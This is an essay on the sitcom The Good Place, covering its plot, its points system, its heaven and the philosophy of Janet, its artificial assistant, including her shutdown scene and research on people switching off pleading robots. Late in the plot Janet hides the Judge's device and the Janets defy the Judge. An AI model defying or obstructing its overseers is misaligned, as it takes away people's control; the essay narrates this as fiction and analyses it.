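# The Good Place: Janet as an artificial mind and a paradise that goes wrong

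## The story, the rules of its afterlife and Janet's part in it

*The Good Place* is an American fantasy comedy about life after death. Michael Schur, who had worked on *The Office* and *Parks and Recreation*, created it for NBC, which aired its 53 episodes over four seasons from September 2016 to January 2020. In the series, accountants assign points to everything a person does on Earth. People with the very highest totals go to the Good Place, where they can have whatever they wish for. Everyone else goes to the Bad Place, where demons torture them for ever. A Judge settles disputes between the two.

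Six characters carry the story:

- Eleanor Shellstrop (Kristen Bell), a selfish saleswoman from Phoenix, Arizona, who made her living selling worthless medicine to the old and sick.
- Chidi Anagonye (William Jackson Harper), a Senegalese professor of moral philosophy who can barely make a decision, and who died on a pavement while trying to choose a bar.
- Tahani Al-Jamil (Jameela Jamil), a rich English philanthropist whose good works were mostly an attempt to outshine her sister.
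- Jason Mendoza (Manny Jacinto), an amateur DJ and drug dealer from Jacksonville, Florida, who suffocated in a safe during a robbery.
- Michael (Ted Danson), an architect, which here means an immortal official who designs a part of the afterlife.
- Janet (D'Arcy Carden), a built assistant who knows everything and can produce any object.

### The false paradise

Eleanor dies and wakes up in the afterlife, where Michael welcomes her to the Good Place. He congratulates her on a career of getting innocent people off death row, shows her a house designed to her taste and introduces Chidi as her soulmate. She confesses to Chidi that the career is not hers, and after agonising over it he agrees to teach her ethics, starting with Kant, so that she might come to deserve her place. Tahani's soulmate, a silent Buddhist monk called Jianyu, turns out to be Jason, who is also there under someone else's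 name and joins the lessons. Meanwhile the neighbourhood keeps breaking down, with storms of rubbish and a growing sinkhole, and Eleanor finally admits in public that she is the cause.

Shawn, posing as a judge, rules that two of the four must go to the Bad Place. As they quarrel over which two, Eleanor realises that they are already there, and that somebody planned for them to make one another miserable from the start. Michael is a demon, the neighbours are demons playing parts, and Shawn is Michael's boss. Michael had promised Shawn that the four would torture each other for a thousand years. The premise comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *No Exit*, the origin of the line "Hell is other people", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Good Place, The*.

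Michael gets one more chance, so he wipes the four humans' memories and starts again. But Eleanor has hidden a note in Janet's mouth telling herself to find Chidi, and the second attempt soon collapses. Shawn has forbidden a third, but Michael secretly runs it and then hundreds more. Each time Eleanor, or in one case Jason, works out where they are. By attempt 802, Michael's demon actors are on strike and one of them, Vicky, is threatening to tell Shawn. Michael offers the humans a deal. He will restart the neighbourhood with their memories intact, they will pretend to suffer, and he will try to get them all into the real Good Place. Eleanor agrees on condition that he attends Chidi's ethics classes.

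At first Michael only wants to save himself, and he is a terrible student. When the class reaches the trolley problem, which asks whether to steer a runaway trolley into one person to spare five, he puts Chidi at the controls of a lifelike simulation and enjoys the result, though he later apologises. By the end of the second season, the group is fleeing through the Bad Place to reach the Judge. They are one badge short of what they need to use the portal, so Michael gives Eleanor his own and stays behind to face Shawn.

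The Judge tests the four humans and they fail as a group. Michael, whom Janet has rescued, argues that they have become better people since they died, which the immortals had thought impossible. The Judge suspects that they improved only to earn a reward. To find out, Michael rewinds time and saves each of them from dying, and they return to their lives on Earth with no memory of the afterlife.

### The points system

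On Earth they reform for about six months and then relapse. Michael breaks the rules to bring them together in Australia, where Chidi is running a study with a neuroscientist, Simone Garnett. When the four catch him and Janet at a portal, the two have to explain the afterlife, and knowing about it bars the four from earning more points. De Marco noted in *The Good Place, the Bad Place, and the Ugly Consequences* (2019) that the series suggests an act earns nothing if a person does it only to raise their own score. The four decide to spend their remaining time helping other people get into the Good Place.

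Michael visits Doug Forcett, a Canadian who guessed how the afterlife works while on magic mushrooms in the 1970s and has lived frugally and miserably ever since to earn points. In the Accounting office, the head accountant, Neil, tells Michael that even Doug is on course for the Bad Place, and that nobody has reached the Good Place in 521 years. Michael suspects tampering, but Neil rules it out. He explains that whenever somebody does something new, an accountant sets its value based on the intention, the effects and other factors, and three billion other accountants check the figure.

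Michael finds the explanation in a ledger of everyone named Doug. In 1534, Douglas Wynegar of Hawkhurst, England, picked roses, walked them over to his grandmother and earned 145 points. In 2009, Doug Ewing of Scaggsville, Maryland, also gave his grandmother roses, but lost four points. He had ordered them on a phone made in a sweatshop. Exploited migrant workers had picked them from fields full of toxic pesticide, the delivery had covered thousands of miles, and the money went to a racist billionaire who harassed his female staff. In modern life, every ordinary purchase contributes to harms the buyer never intended, and the accountants deduct points for them.

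De Marco noticed a problem with this. If every remote consequence counts, the roses of 1534 are probably among the distant causes of some present-day harm too, and people in Wynegar's time should have been losing points just as Ewing does. The system must therefore stop counting somewhere. If it stopped at the doer's death, a suicide bomber would lose no points for the victims. If it counted only direct effects, or stopped wherever another person acts, Ewing would lose no points either, since all his losses depend on what other people do. The rule that fits both cases is to count only what a person could reasonably have been expected to foresee. That would explain why Ewing loses points and Wynegar doesn't, though De Marco wondered whether a man buying flowers can really be expected to foresee all this. The Judge ends up with a similar doubt. After Jason makes an impassioned speech about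 how hard human life is, she lives on Earth for a while and returns conceding that people may be better than their point totals suggest.

### The new system

Michael had already asked the committee that runs the Good Place for help while he still suspected tampering. Its members were appalled and proposed to act at once, but their plan allowed 400 years to pick a team of investigators and, as Den of Geek's *The Good Place Season 3 Episode 10 Review* recounts, another thousand for the committee to investigate itself for bias.

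Chidi suggests repeating the original experiment on new people, which would be quicker. Michael builds another imitation Good Place, where four moderately bad humans have a year to improve. Shawn picks people who will hurt the group, including Simone, Chidi's ex-girlfriend from Earth. Rather than risk spoiling the test, Chidi has Michael erase his memories, including those of Eleanor, whom he now loves. One of Shawn's four turns out to be a demon in disguise, and the Judge has Chidi take the empty place.

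At the end of the year, Chidi, Simone and a gossip columnist named John have all gained points. Brent, an arrogant executive, has lost points, but his score rises in the final moments when he starts an apology to Chidi that he doesn't finish. The Judge accepts that the points system is broken. To fix it, she decides to erase every human being, living and dead, and start again.

Chidi, his memories restored, works out an alternative with the others. Each dead person will go through tests built around their own moral failings. Those who fail will lose their memories and try again, as many times as it takes, keeping a trace of what they learned as a conscience. Shawn refuses until he admits that torture now bores him. Once he agrees, the Judge drops her plan, and the demons retrain to design the tests. As a reward, the four humans travel with Michael and Janet to the real Good Place, where they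 find that the residents need help too.

### Janet

Schur first imagined Janet as a kiosk. He thought his heaven should have a "centralized information database", where the dead could learn who killed John F. Kennedy or whether a girl in fourth grade had liked them. He then decided that a person, or something that looked like one, would be more fun, as he recalled in the Daily Herald's *How D'Arcy Carden finally found her 'Good Place'*. He auditioned everyone from 13-year-old boys to 75-year-old women, using a dummy scene about a firm that made defective dolls to keep the premise secret. Carden, then 36 and known mainly for improv comedy, got the part, and Schur credits her with showing him what Janet was. When NBC announced the casting, he kept up the secrecy by telling the press that Janet was a violin salesman with a chequered past, according to Carden in TVLine's *The Good Place Stars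 And Creator Talk Bad Karma, Janet's New Romance* (2017).

There are many Janets, and Carden plays them all. Good Janets are helpful, Bad Janets are rude, and a beige, monotone Neutral Janet works in Accounting. Each lives in her own void, a boundless empty space. A Good Janet's void is white and, according to The Good Place Wiki, holds a computerised catalogue. A Good Janet can answer any question and create any object with a thought. She also keeps a neighbourhood running and is programmed to make its humans happy.

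Michael needed a Good Janet because a Bad Janet cannot be helpful. TV Tropes, in its recap of "Janet and Michael", records that one melted when he tried to make her help. So he took a Good Janet from the warehouse where they were kept, which was unlocked. Overthinking It (2017) quotes his explanation: "They're good, so they're… trusting, and stupid." He switched her on and told her he was a Good Place architect, and they built the neighbourhood together. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says he also reprogrammed her, but summaries of the episode that shows the theft mention only the lie. Janet therefore spends the whole first season helping to torture four people without knowing it.

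Early on, Janet tries out one odd personality after another to seem more human. Chidi then accidentally shuts her down in a struggle over her off-switch. She comes back with no memories and much reduced powers, and for a time she hands over cactuses when asked for Eleanor's file. In this state she is kind to Jason, and he decides to marry her. Schur explained the match between an all-knowing being and a very dim man by telling TVLine that about 18 seconds after a reboot, the two "will be at the exact same intelligence level". Janet develops feelings for Jason too. When Michael finds out and decides to reboot her, she runs away with Jason and Eleanor to the Medium Place, the private, mediocre afterlife of a lawyer named Mindy St. Claire.

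Michael eventually reboots her, and does so again with each new attempt at the neighbourhood, more than 800 times. Each reboot erases her memories but makes her more capable. In "Team Cockroach", from the second season of *The Good Place* (2017), she explains that a Janet gains "social awareness and abilities" every time, so she may now be the most advanced Janet in the universe. She demonstrates by patting her head and rubbing her belly at the same time.

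Jason, who no longer remembers his marriage to Janet, starts a relationship with Tahani, and the couple ask Janet to be their counsellor. Over a month of sessions their relationship improves, but Janet begins to malfunction. She loses a thumb, coughs up a frog and warns Michael that the errors could bring down the neighbourhood. In "Janet and Michael", broadcast in October 2017, he goes through her user's manual with her in his office. According to a passage quoted in Den of Geek's *The Good Place Season 2 Episode 7 Review*, glitches may mean that a Janet is "processing information that's at odds with objective truth". Michael assumes he is the cause, since he has lied to her from the day he stole her. Then Tahani and Jason walk in, and all four of them briefly drop into a black void. After the couple leave, Janet says how happy she is for them and vomits a fountain of pennies over the desk.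 The glitches come from her own lie, which she had been telling without knowing it, to hide even from herself that she still loves Jason.

Her solution is for Michael to destroy her. She cheerfully recommends using a paperclip on a small hole in her neck, which would shrink her to the size of a marble. He makes one excuse after another before admitting that he can't do it because she is his friend. By then he has known her for centuries, but Uproxx's *'Janet And Michael' Bond On A Wonderful 'The Good Place'* points out that, because of the reboots, she has known him for only a few weeks. They ask Eleanor for help instead. Eleanor talks Janet through her feelings and suggests a rebound. Janet takes the advice literally and makes a boyfriend, Derek, who can speak like an adult but otherwise has the mind of an excitable baby.

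Derek does not help. Tahani and Jason, still unaware, ask Janet to marry them to each other, and Eleanor has to tell them the truth. Janet deactivates Derek but later brings him back to drive a decoy train during the escape from the neighbourhood. He ends up living with Mindy, who reboots him repeatedly, and he too grows smarter and more refined each time. Janet still loves Jason and tells him so at the end of the second season, shortly before he returns to Earth and forgets her again.

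In the third season Janet follows the humans to Earth, where she is unsettled to find that she cannot summon anything. Her powers return in time for her to fight off a band of demons, and when more arrive she pulls everyone into her void, which kills the four humans. In "Janet(s)" (December 2018), they discover that they all now look like her. She dresses them differently so that they can tell one another apart and goes with Michael to Accounting, where Neil tells them about the 521 years.

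Back in the void, Jason and Tahani search the catalogue and learn that Janet loves Jason and that the two were once married. Eleanor wants to talk about her romance with Chidi in earlier versions of the neighbourhood. He replies, citing philosophers, that those things happened to a different Chidi. Eleanor loses her sense of who she is and starts flickering through other people's bodies, and the void, which is part of Janet, begins to break up. Janet, across the office with Michael, finds herself singing Cher. Chidi steadies Eleanor by telling her the story of her own life, then kisses her. The four get their own bodies back and tumble out into Accounting. The writers first planned the idea for a single act. In the finished 22-minute episode, Carden plays Janet, Neutral Janet and all four humans, including Eleanor pretending to be Jason.

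Janet and Jason start seeing each other soon afterwards. For the new experiment, Janet creates artificial residents to fill out the imitation Good Place. She breaks off the romance for the year so she can concentrate on running the neighbourhood. The demons kidnap her and put a Bad Janet in her place. Jason realises that the substitute isn't Janet, and he and Michael go to the Bad Place and bring her back.

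The impostor spends six months as a prisoner. Michael tells her about the experiment, then lets her go with a copy of a manifesto that he and Janet have written about human beings. She shares it with other Janets. When the Judge reaches for the device that will erase humanity, Janet hides it, and Janets of every kind come to the chamber to say they agree with the manifesto. The Judge has to search their voids one at a time, which gives Chidi hours to devise the new system.

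## Whether Janet is a robot, a program or a person

Throughout the series people call Janet a robot or a girl, and she corrects them. The Spool's *I'm Not a Girl* (2019) quotes an exchange from the end of the third season in which Eleanor tells her that "for a robot, you make a really good girl friend" and Janet replies, "I'm one out of three of those things." So she accepts "friend" and rejects "robot" and "girl". It is less clear what she means by rejecting "robot", because the word can imply a mechanical body, an artificial origin or the status of a mere tool.

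Janet's denial that she is a robot is most convincing about her body, because nothing suggests that she has motors or wiring. She lives in a void that is part of her, and when she malfunctions she coughs up a frog. Her gadget-like controls are jokes about consumer electronics. In one episode of *The Good Place*, the instruction for activating her is to press her nose for three seconds. According to TV Tropes, Michael once needs a four-digit PIN, 0000, and The A.V. Club's *The Good Place leaps into the unknown—and greatness* reports that the first Janet ever made ran on a click wheel.

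Janet's origin is artificial, though. In first-season lines quoted in *The Other Secret Twist* (James, 2018), she calls herself "anthropomorphized" and "built to make your life easier". If a robot is any artificial agent, Janet is one. "Program" fits her partly. Her makers programmed her to keep humans happy, and she can upload her knowledge again after a shutdown, but nothing in the series suggests that she runs on separate hardware.

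The same first-season lines make it unlikely that "not a robot" originally meant "more than a tool", because they present Janet as a thing built to make your life easier, which fairly describes a tool. But by the time she defies the Judge to save humanity, she has aims of her own and acts on them.

James, a philosopher, thinks the two wrong names belong together. "Robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour, and "girl" is what people have long called grown women in service jobs. She thinks characters keep using both words because Janet fetches things and looks feminine. To the objection that a nearly all-powerful being can't be a subordinate, James replies that giving one woman great power can leave the expectation of service intact. Fan (2023) makes a related point about a real product in *Reverse Engineering the Gendered Design of Amazon's Alexa*, arguing that Amazon's voice assistant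 mirrors work traditionally left to women. The complaint in The Spool's essay is different: many nonbinary viewers have adopted Janet as one of their own, but the joke relies on the audience finding her obviously girlish, and she has no gender only because she isn't human. James wrote two episodes into the third season, before the Janets' revolt, so her reading fits the early Janet better than the later one.

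### The off-switch scene

Whether Janet is a person depends a good deal on whether she can feel anything, and she gives her own answer in the first-season episode "The Eternal Shriek". Michael has announced his retirement, which turns out to mean everlasting torture, and he can only get there on a train that Janet drives. Eleanor decides to shut Janet down, which would save Michael and protect Eleanor's secret.

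Janet doesn't mind being shut down. She tells Eleanor and Chidi that she can't die because she isn't alive, and that she feels no pain. She also warns them that, as a safeguard against accidents, her designers made her beg for her life whenever anyone nears the button. When they approach, she sobs and begs, pausing to reassure them that none of it is real, and produces a photograph of her three children, one of whom has asthma. The photograph is a stock image from a children's awards show. Eleanor knows the begging is part of the safeguard but backs away anyway, and Chidi can't go through with it either. Then Jason wanders up and reaches for the button. Chidi lunges to stop him but hits it himself, and Janet falls face first into the sand.

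Nicholas Proferes, who teaches AI ethics at Arizona State University, uses the scene to introduce sentience, as he describes in the Blog of the APA's *"Chidi Kills Janet!" Unpacking Sentience and the Moral Status of AI*. Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. Many philosophers base moral status on it, meaning that a being which can suffer matters for its own sake and others can wrong it. Proferes traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that animals deserve moral consideration because they can suffer. By that test, everything depends on whether Janet was afraid. Her begging is poor evidence that she was:

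1. Behaviour is evidence of a feeling only if it is more likely to occur when the feeling is there than when it isn't.
2. Janet's designers made her beg whenever somebody approaches the button.
3. So she would beg whether or not she was afraid.
4. So her begging gives almost no reason to think that she is afraid.

The odds that Janet is afraid, once she has begged, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the probability that she begs if afraid and divided by the probability that she begs if not. If the safeguard always works, both probabilities are close to 1, so the odds stay about the same. Her begging is therefore no evidence either that she is afraid or that she feels nothing.

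Step 3 is the most doubtful. Designers who wanted convincing pleas might have got them by making Janet capable of fear. Crying evolved in babies, and nobody concludes from this that a crying baby feels nothing. But there is independent evidence that distress causes the crying, since babies' nervous systems resemble those of adults who can describe distress. Eleanor and Chidi have no comparable evidence about Janet, only her assurance that the safeguard works without fear.

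Janet's statement that she feels nothing is no better as evidence than her begging. A designer who wants people to feel comfortable about rebooting a Janet has an obvious motive to make her say it, and a Janet programmed to say it would do so whether or not it was true, so the ratio is again about 1. Proferes reports that his students often point out, rightly in his view, that Janet has warned in advance that her begging is a trick. But she has claimed both that she will beg when Eleanor and Chidi approach and that she will feel nothing when she does. They can check the first claim within seconds, but its being right doesn't confirm the second, which they can't check. The fact that she isn't alive is also weak evidence that she feels nothing, unless only living things can feel, which is part of what is in dispute.

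Janet's unplanned behaviour is better evidence of feeling than her scripted behaviour, because a script doesn't already account for it. The best example is her run of malfunctions in the second season, over a love for Jason that she had hidden from herself. No designer would want an assistant to endanger the neighbourhood because two of its residents were happy. Ordinary faults are unplanned too, and a computer can crash without being sad, but Janet's malfunctions flare up specifically around Jason and when she says she is pleased for him. This pattern should raise one's estimate that she has feelings by more than any amount of begging would, though the explanation in her manual, a conflict with the truth, involves no feelings and so leaves room for doubt.

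They also make her earlier denial less credible. If Janet could be sincerely wrong about loving Jason, she could have been wrong about having no feelings at all. This doesn't show that she had feelings on the beach, since she had changed a great deal by the time she was wrong about Jason.

### What a reboot destroys

Chidi is uneasy about Eleanor's plan because a reboot would undo Janet's learning and growth, not because it might cause her pain. Janet has just told them that there have been 25 generations of Janets, each building on the wisdom of the one before. Losing that wisdom could be a pity in the way that losing an archive is. Whether the reboot would also wrong Janet herself depends on whether things can go well or badly for her.

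Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that things can go well or badly for some artificial systems even if the systems have no conscious experience. Their main case is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with written records of its observations, goals and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. On a popular theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and this agent seems to have desires in that sense. If getting what one desires is also part of wellbeing, the agent can be better or worse off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present this as a serious possibility and don't claim to have proved it. On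 a rival theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it, so a system without experiences may have no desires.

If they are right, Janet probably counts as desiring her humans' happiness, because she works steadily for it, and a shutdown stops her from pursuing it. It is much less clear that she desires to survive. In the off-switch scene she begs, but she also tells the people approaching the button to go ahead. So the argument gives her some claim to consideration in the first season, but it doesn't show that a reboot seriously harms her.

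Losing her memories may also make Janet a different person after a reboot. In "Janet(s)", Chidi lectures on John Locke, who based personal identity on continuity of consciousness and memory. The philosopher Todd May had given the same lecture to the show's writers, according to Imaginary Worlds' *Making The Good Places Better*. If Locke is right, the Janet who revives at her own wake is somebody new. She can upload all the knowledge in the universe again in a few days, but this doesn't restore her memories of her time with Eleanor and the others. Chidi is therefore right about her memories but, at least in the long run, wrong about her growth, since a Janet becomes more capable with each reboot. Michael also wiped the four humans' memories hundreds of times. If memory is what matters, it would be odd to call that a wrong against them but routine maintenance for Janet.

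### How people treat machines that plead

In the off-switch scene, Janet pleads while explaining that her pleas mean nothing. James objects to treating this as comedy and thinks that viewers who laugh at it, and then at hundreds more reboots, are learning to disregard someone who says no. Researchers have tested how people respond when a real machine pleads, but only in single encounters, so their results can't show how repetition affects people.

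In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for about eight minutes with a cat-like robot called iCat. A voice on the intercom then told them to switch the robot off, which would permanently erase its memory and personality, and the robot began to beg. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* reports that people hesitated for 34.5 seconds on average if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and for 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* says that everyone eventually switched it off and that a scientist forced them to, whereas *Good News* says they could have left it on.

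Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, compared a begging robot with a silent one, which the earlier study had not done. They recruited 89 people in Germany, nearly all students, and analysed results from 85, excluding four because of technical problems. Each person spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao chatted and joked about itself with some people, and was polite and businesslike with others. An experimenter then said over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao protested to about half of them, saying "I am scared that it will not brighten up again!"

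Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the protest left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard nothing. Among those who switched it off, the protest roughly doubled the average delay, from 4.7 to 10 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the chatty robot to be harder to switch off, but chattiness made no significant difference to how many people left Nao on. The longest delays came when the businesslike robot protested, averaging 14.4 seconds against 6.2 for the chatty one. They suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed. But delays among people who heard the businesslike robot protest varied enormously, so a few very slow people may account for much of the average. Janet is very like the businesslike Nao, because she is flat and factual until someone nears her button.

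The 13 people who left Nao on gave different reasons, so we can't conclude that they all thought it had feelings. Some felt sorry for it or said that it didn't want to be switched off, but others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of breaking something, or noted that they had been given a choice. People will also act against their sympathy if told to. Horstmann and colleagues describe another of Bartneck's experiments, in which participants had to give a robot electric shocks, as in Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience. Although visibly uncomfortable, all of them went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in the corresponding version with a human victim.

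Both of these older experiments used robots that had almost no intelligence and were controlled by a hidden operator. In 2018 Bartneck told Popular Science, "The robots of today do not care." More recently, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 American adults rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant and an adult human, on scales from 0 to 100. For the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, the ratings for ChatGPT and Siri were no different from the rock's. The highest-rated AI was Jennie, a robot puppy, at 17, while the adult human got 97.

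People were more generous about moral status. When asked how wrong it would be to harm each thing and how much moral concern it deserved, they put every AI above the rock and below the ant, with Jennie at 36. They gave more moral concern to the AIs they thought could feel more, and this mattered over twice as much as how well they thought an AI could plan and act. So most people seem to apply something like Bentham's test, but not strictly, since they gave some concern to machines they believed felt almost nothing. Eleanor does much the same when she backs away from a photograph she knows is fake.

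Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated autonomy from sentience in four experiments with 2,702 people. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In some versions Corion was autonomous. It could turn itself on and had stopped its calculations to read about wind. In others it was sentient and had taken intense pleasure in a cool breeze. Overall, sentience did more than autonomy to make people attribute a mind to Corion and extend moral consideration to AIs, while autonomy more reliably made AI seem threatening.

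In the first experiment, which seems to predate ChatGPT, the descriptions covered only Corion's autonomy. People who read that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who read that it wasn't. When later experiments also specified whether Corion could feel, autonomy made much less difference. People apparently treat autonomy as a sign of feeling when they have to guess. They may well do the same with Janet's unplanned behaviour, but an assistant that changes its own goals need not enjoy anything.

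### Where her growth comes from

Janet changes enormously over four seasons, for which there are at least two explanations. Robin L. Zebrowski, in a chapter of *The Good Place and Philosophy*, attributes this change to her body. Human bodies shape experience, memory, thought and language, so some AI researchers have thought that a machine needs a body in the real world to become intelligent. Bodies in the show's afterlife are real enough for demons to torture, and Janet has one too. Over the first three seasons she notices herself changing, although Eleanor at first sees only a "Busty Alexa". Zebrowski takes Janet as a model for how researchers should think about systems developing thoughts and feelings they previously lacked.

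This explains why it matters that Schur gave up his original idea of a kiosk. A kiosk could not lose a thumb, or end up on Earth unable to summon anything. But every Janet has a body, and most show no such development, so a body can't be the whole explanation. "Janet(s)" is also a problem for the theory, because the four humans all take on Janet's appearance and Chidi still lectures like Chidi. How serious the problem is depends on the version of the theory. The philosopher Peter Wolfendale warns in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, published in The Philosopher, that "embodiment" covers a surprising variety of claims. A theory might claim that a mind needs some body in order to develop, or that its particular body shapes each of its thoughts. The humans in Janet's void count only against the second claim.

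The other explanation is social. Sociologists use the term "interaction ritual chain" for a series of encounters in which people share attention and emotion, and carry the resulting attachment into the next. In *Constructing a Social Life with Robots*, Kamino, Jung and Sabanović (2024) applied this idea to real robots and their owners in homes, cafes, shops and meet-ups, and concluded that a robot's features alone don't make it social. Malte Jung said in Tech Briefs' *People, Not Design Features, Make a Robot Social* that sociality comes from "interactions people have with each other around the machine".

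This theory explains things about Janet that her body does not. She differs from the Janets in the warehouse because Jason was kind to her, a couple brought her their troubles and Michael came to call her his friend. The theory also fits the captured Bad Janet, who changes sides after talking with Michael though her body stays the same. But neither theory predicts that Janet improves with each reboot. She and the humans forget every attempt, so only Michael's memory could link one to the next.

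*From Interiority to Interaction*, which draws on studies of technology in Japanese society, describes how machines already maintain emotional bonds, take part in rituals and assume kinship roles, and holds that this has less to do with their inner lives than with how the interaction goes. This social account explains well how Janet comes to be treated as a friend, but it doesn't show that she is sentient, because a machine could fill the same place in people's lives and feel nothing.

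Details from the series can't decide between these theories, since Janet improves with each reboot only because the writers said so. They can also make it true that she loves Jason and let the audience know it, whereas nobody dealing with a real machine has access to such a fact. A human actress also plays her, which makes it hard for viewers to imagine that she isn't conscious. A fictional case can still test a general principle. Someone who holds that nothing artificial could ever matter morally, but finds that it would be wrong to destroy the later Janet, has a reason to give up the principle or to say what she lacks. Zebrowski's suggestion that researchers should learn from her is reasonable as a source of hypotheses, but they would have to test those hypotheses on something a writer doesn't control.

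## The heaven where every wish is granted

When the four humans reach the real Good Place, in the episode "Patty", Chidi immediately asks to meet a philosopher. Janet tells him that Socrates, Plato and Aristotle went to the Bad Place, but Hypatia of Alexandria got in. Hypatia (Lisa Kudrow) asks everyone to call her Patty and can't remember the word "philosopher". She manages some small talk, forgets what she was saying, and begs Chidi and Eleanor for help.

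Hypatia explains that newcomers discover anything is possible, so they do everything, "and then you're done. But you still have infinity left", as Church Life Journal quotes her. TV Insider's *Paradise Is Another Problem for the Group to Solve* quotes her as adding that "when perfection goes on forever, you become this glassy-eyed, mush person." She is ashamed of having forgotten the learning that made her famous. Other residents are worse off, and answer Tahani in a monotone when she tries to chat. Meanwhile, Jason has gone through one of the green doors, which lead to any time or place, real or imagined. He fulfilled his lifelong dream of racing go-karts against monkeys, but got bored almost at once.

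The committee in charge has run out of ideas. It tricks Michael into signing a scroll that makes him an architect, tells him the place is now his problem and flees. According to The Good Place Wiki's *Chapter 51*, the proposals he finds in the empty offices include music that people can eat, giant mini doughnuts and bigger horns for the unicorns. All of these would add pleasures for residents who are already sick of them.

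Eleanor reminds Michael that she once told him humans are always a little sad because they know they will die, and that this knowledge gives life meaning. So Michael creates the final door. Residents may stay as long as they like and, when they feel ready, walk through it and end their existence. Janet can promise only that it will be peaceful. The crowd stares, then cheers, and a real party starts. Hypatia tells Chidi that she will stay a while to relearn what she has forgotten.

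KQED's review drew two separate lessons from these last episodes, that "a frictionless existence is meaningless" and that mortality gives life meaning. Life in the real Good Place is both endless and effortless, and either could have dulled the residents. Eleanor's door only lets them end their lives there. If the lack of effort dulled them, the door doesn't address the cause.

### Who leaves and who stays

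The finale, "Whenever You're Ready", covers an immense stretch of time. Eugene Schlesinger of Santa Clara University puts it at 3,230.52 Jeremy Bearimys, the show's unit for the afterlife's looping time.

Jason is ready first. After thousands of attempts, he plays a perfect game of *Madden NFL*, the football video game, and feels a great calm. Janet walks him to the door, an arch in a forest, where he can't find the necklace he made so that she would remember him. She doesn't need it, because "To me, remembering moments with you is the same as living in them," as she says in dialogue quoted in Book and Film Globe's *The Good Place's Suicide Solution*.

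Chidi has felt complete since he saw Eleanor and her mother make peace, but has stayed because he knew Eleanor couldn't accept his leaving. She takes him to Athens and Paris to change his mind, and he agrees to stay. Then she remembers T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, which holds that people should live by principles nobody could reasonably reject, and decides that a rule keeping Chidi there for her sake is selfish. On their last night he compares a person to a wave, a form the water takes for a while before it returns to the ocean. He leaves before she wakes. Jason steps out from behind a tree by the door. He had found the necklace and waited in the forest for ages for Janet to come back, living like the monk he once pretended to be. He gives it to her and follows Chidi through the door.

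Tahani works through a long list of skills, including carpentry, cooking and engineering. Her parents arrive, reformed by their own tests, and apologise to her and her sister. When she finishes her list, she invites her friends to a farewell, but then realises that leaving would waste everything she has learned. She becomes an apprentice architect instead, and *Time* notes that no human has done this before.

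Michael wants to leave too, but the door doesn't work for him, so Eleanor persuades the Judge to make him human and send him to Earth. Eleanor also talks Mindy St. Claire into leaving the Medium Place and taking the tests, with Tahani as her future architect. She goes through the door herself only after helping them both. The Good Place Wiki's *Chapter 52* describes her breaking up into sparks, one of which drifts to Earth and prompts a stranger to deliver a stray letter to Michael. Janet remains, apparently for ever, but she never feels that Jason has left her because of the way she experiences time.

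### Whether an endless life must go stale

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that nobody has good reason to want to live for ever. His example came from a play by Karel Čapek that Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Thanks to an elixir, Elina Makropulos has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored and cold, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought that this would happen to anyone, for roughly these reasons:

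1. Some desires assume that one will be alive, such as wanting a comfortable bed tonight. Others, which he called categorical desires, give one a reason to be alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up.
2. A person with no categorical desires left has nothing to live for, and going on becomes tedious.
3. If a person's character stays much the same, it can support only so many categorical desires, and an endless life will use them up.
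4. If the character changes enough to keep producing new ones, the later person may not be the same person, or may care about nothing that the earlier one wanted to live for.
5. So an endless life ends in tedium or offers the person who now wants it nothing that they want.

Hypatia resembles Elina, but the main characters don't. Robison-Greene (2020), in *The Good Place and the Good Life*, observes that people leave peacefully satisfied and not exactly out of boredom. Mockingbird's *The Despairing Place* disputes this. It says that Chidi had started reading *The Da Vinci Code*, that Jason "was probably just bored", and that neither had a real choice, because there was nothing else for them. Boredom is an unlikely explanation in Jason's case, because someone who found existence tedious would hardly wait alone in a forest for ages to hand over a necklace, as he did.

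But if Jason is so contented, it is less clear why he should leave. Elina had a reason to end her life because it had become bad. Chidi and Jason have only run out of reasons to continue, which doesn't by itself give them a reason to leave. The finale needs a further premise, that a complete life is better ended than prolonged, but the characters offer only a feeling of readiness.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer doubts that people would run out of reasons to continue. According to a summary of his 1994 paper on immortality in Against Professional Philosophy (2020), he argues that Williams overlooked repeatable pleasures, which never wear out if they are spaced sensibly. A good dish becomes tiresome if it is served at every meal, but not if it is served once a month. Jason's go-karts are an example of bad spacing. In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Fischer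 imagines studying physics, walking by a stream, having dinner with a friend and returning to physics a few days later, and asks why this couldn't continue indefinitely. He would want to live even without projects, just as bored passengers on a long flight, with only a crossword and a dull magazine, don't wish for the plane to explode.

Another objection to Williams concerns change of character. People outgrow their desires within an ordinary lifetime, and a child who learns that she will lose interest in dolls has no reason to dread adulthood. When Eleanor sold worthless medicine, she would have found her later aims ridiculous, yet the change is the best thing that happens to her.

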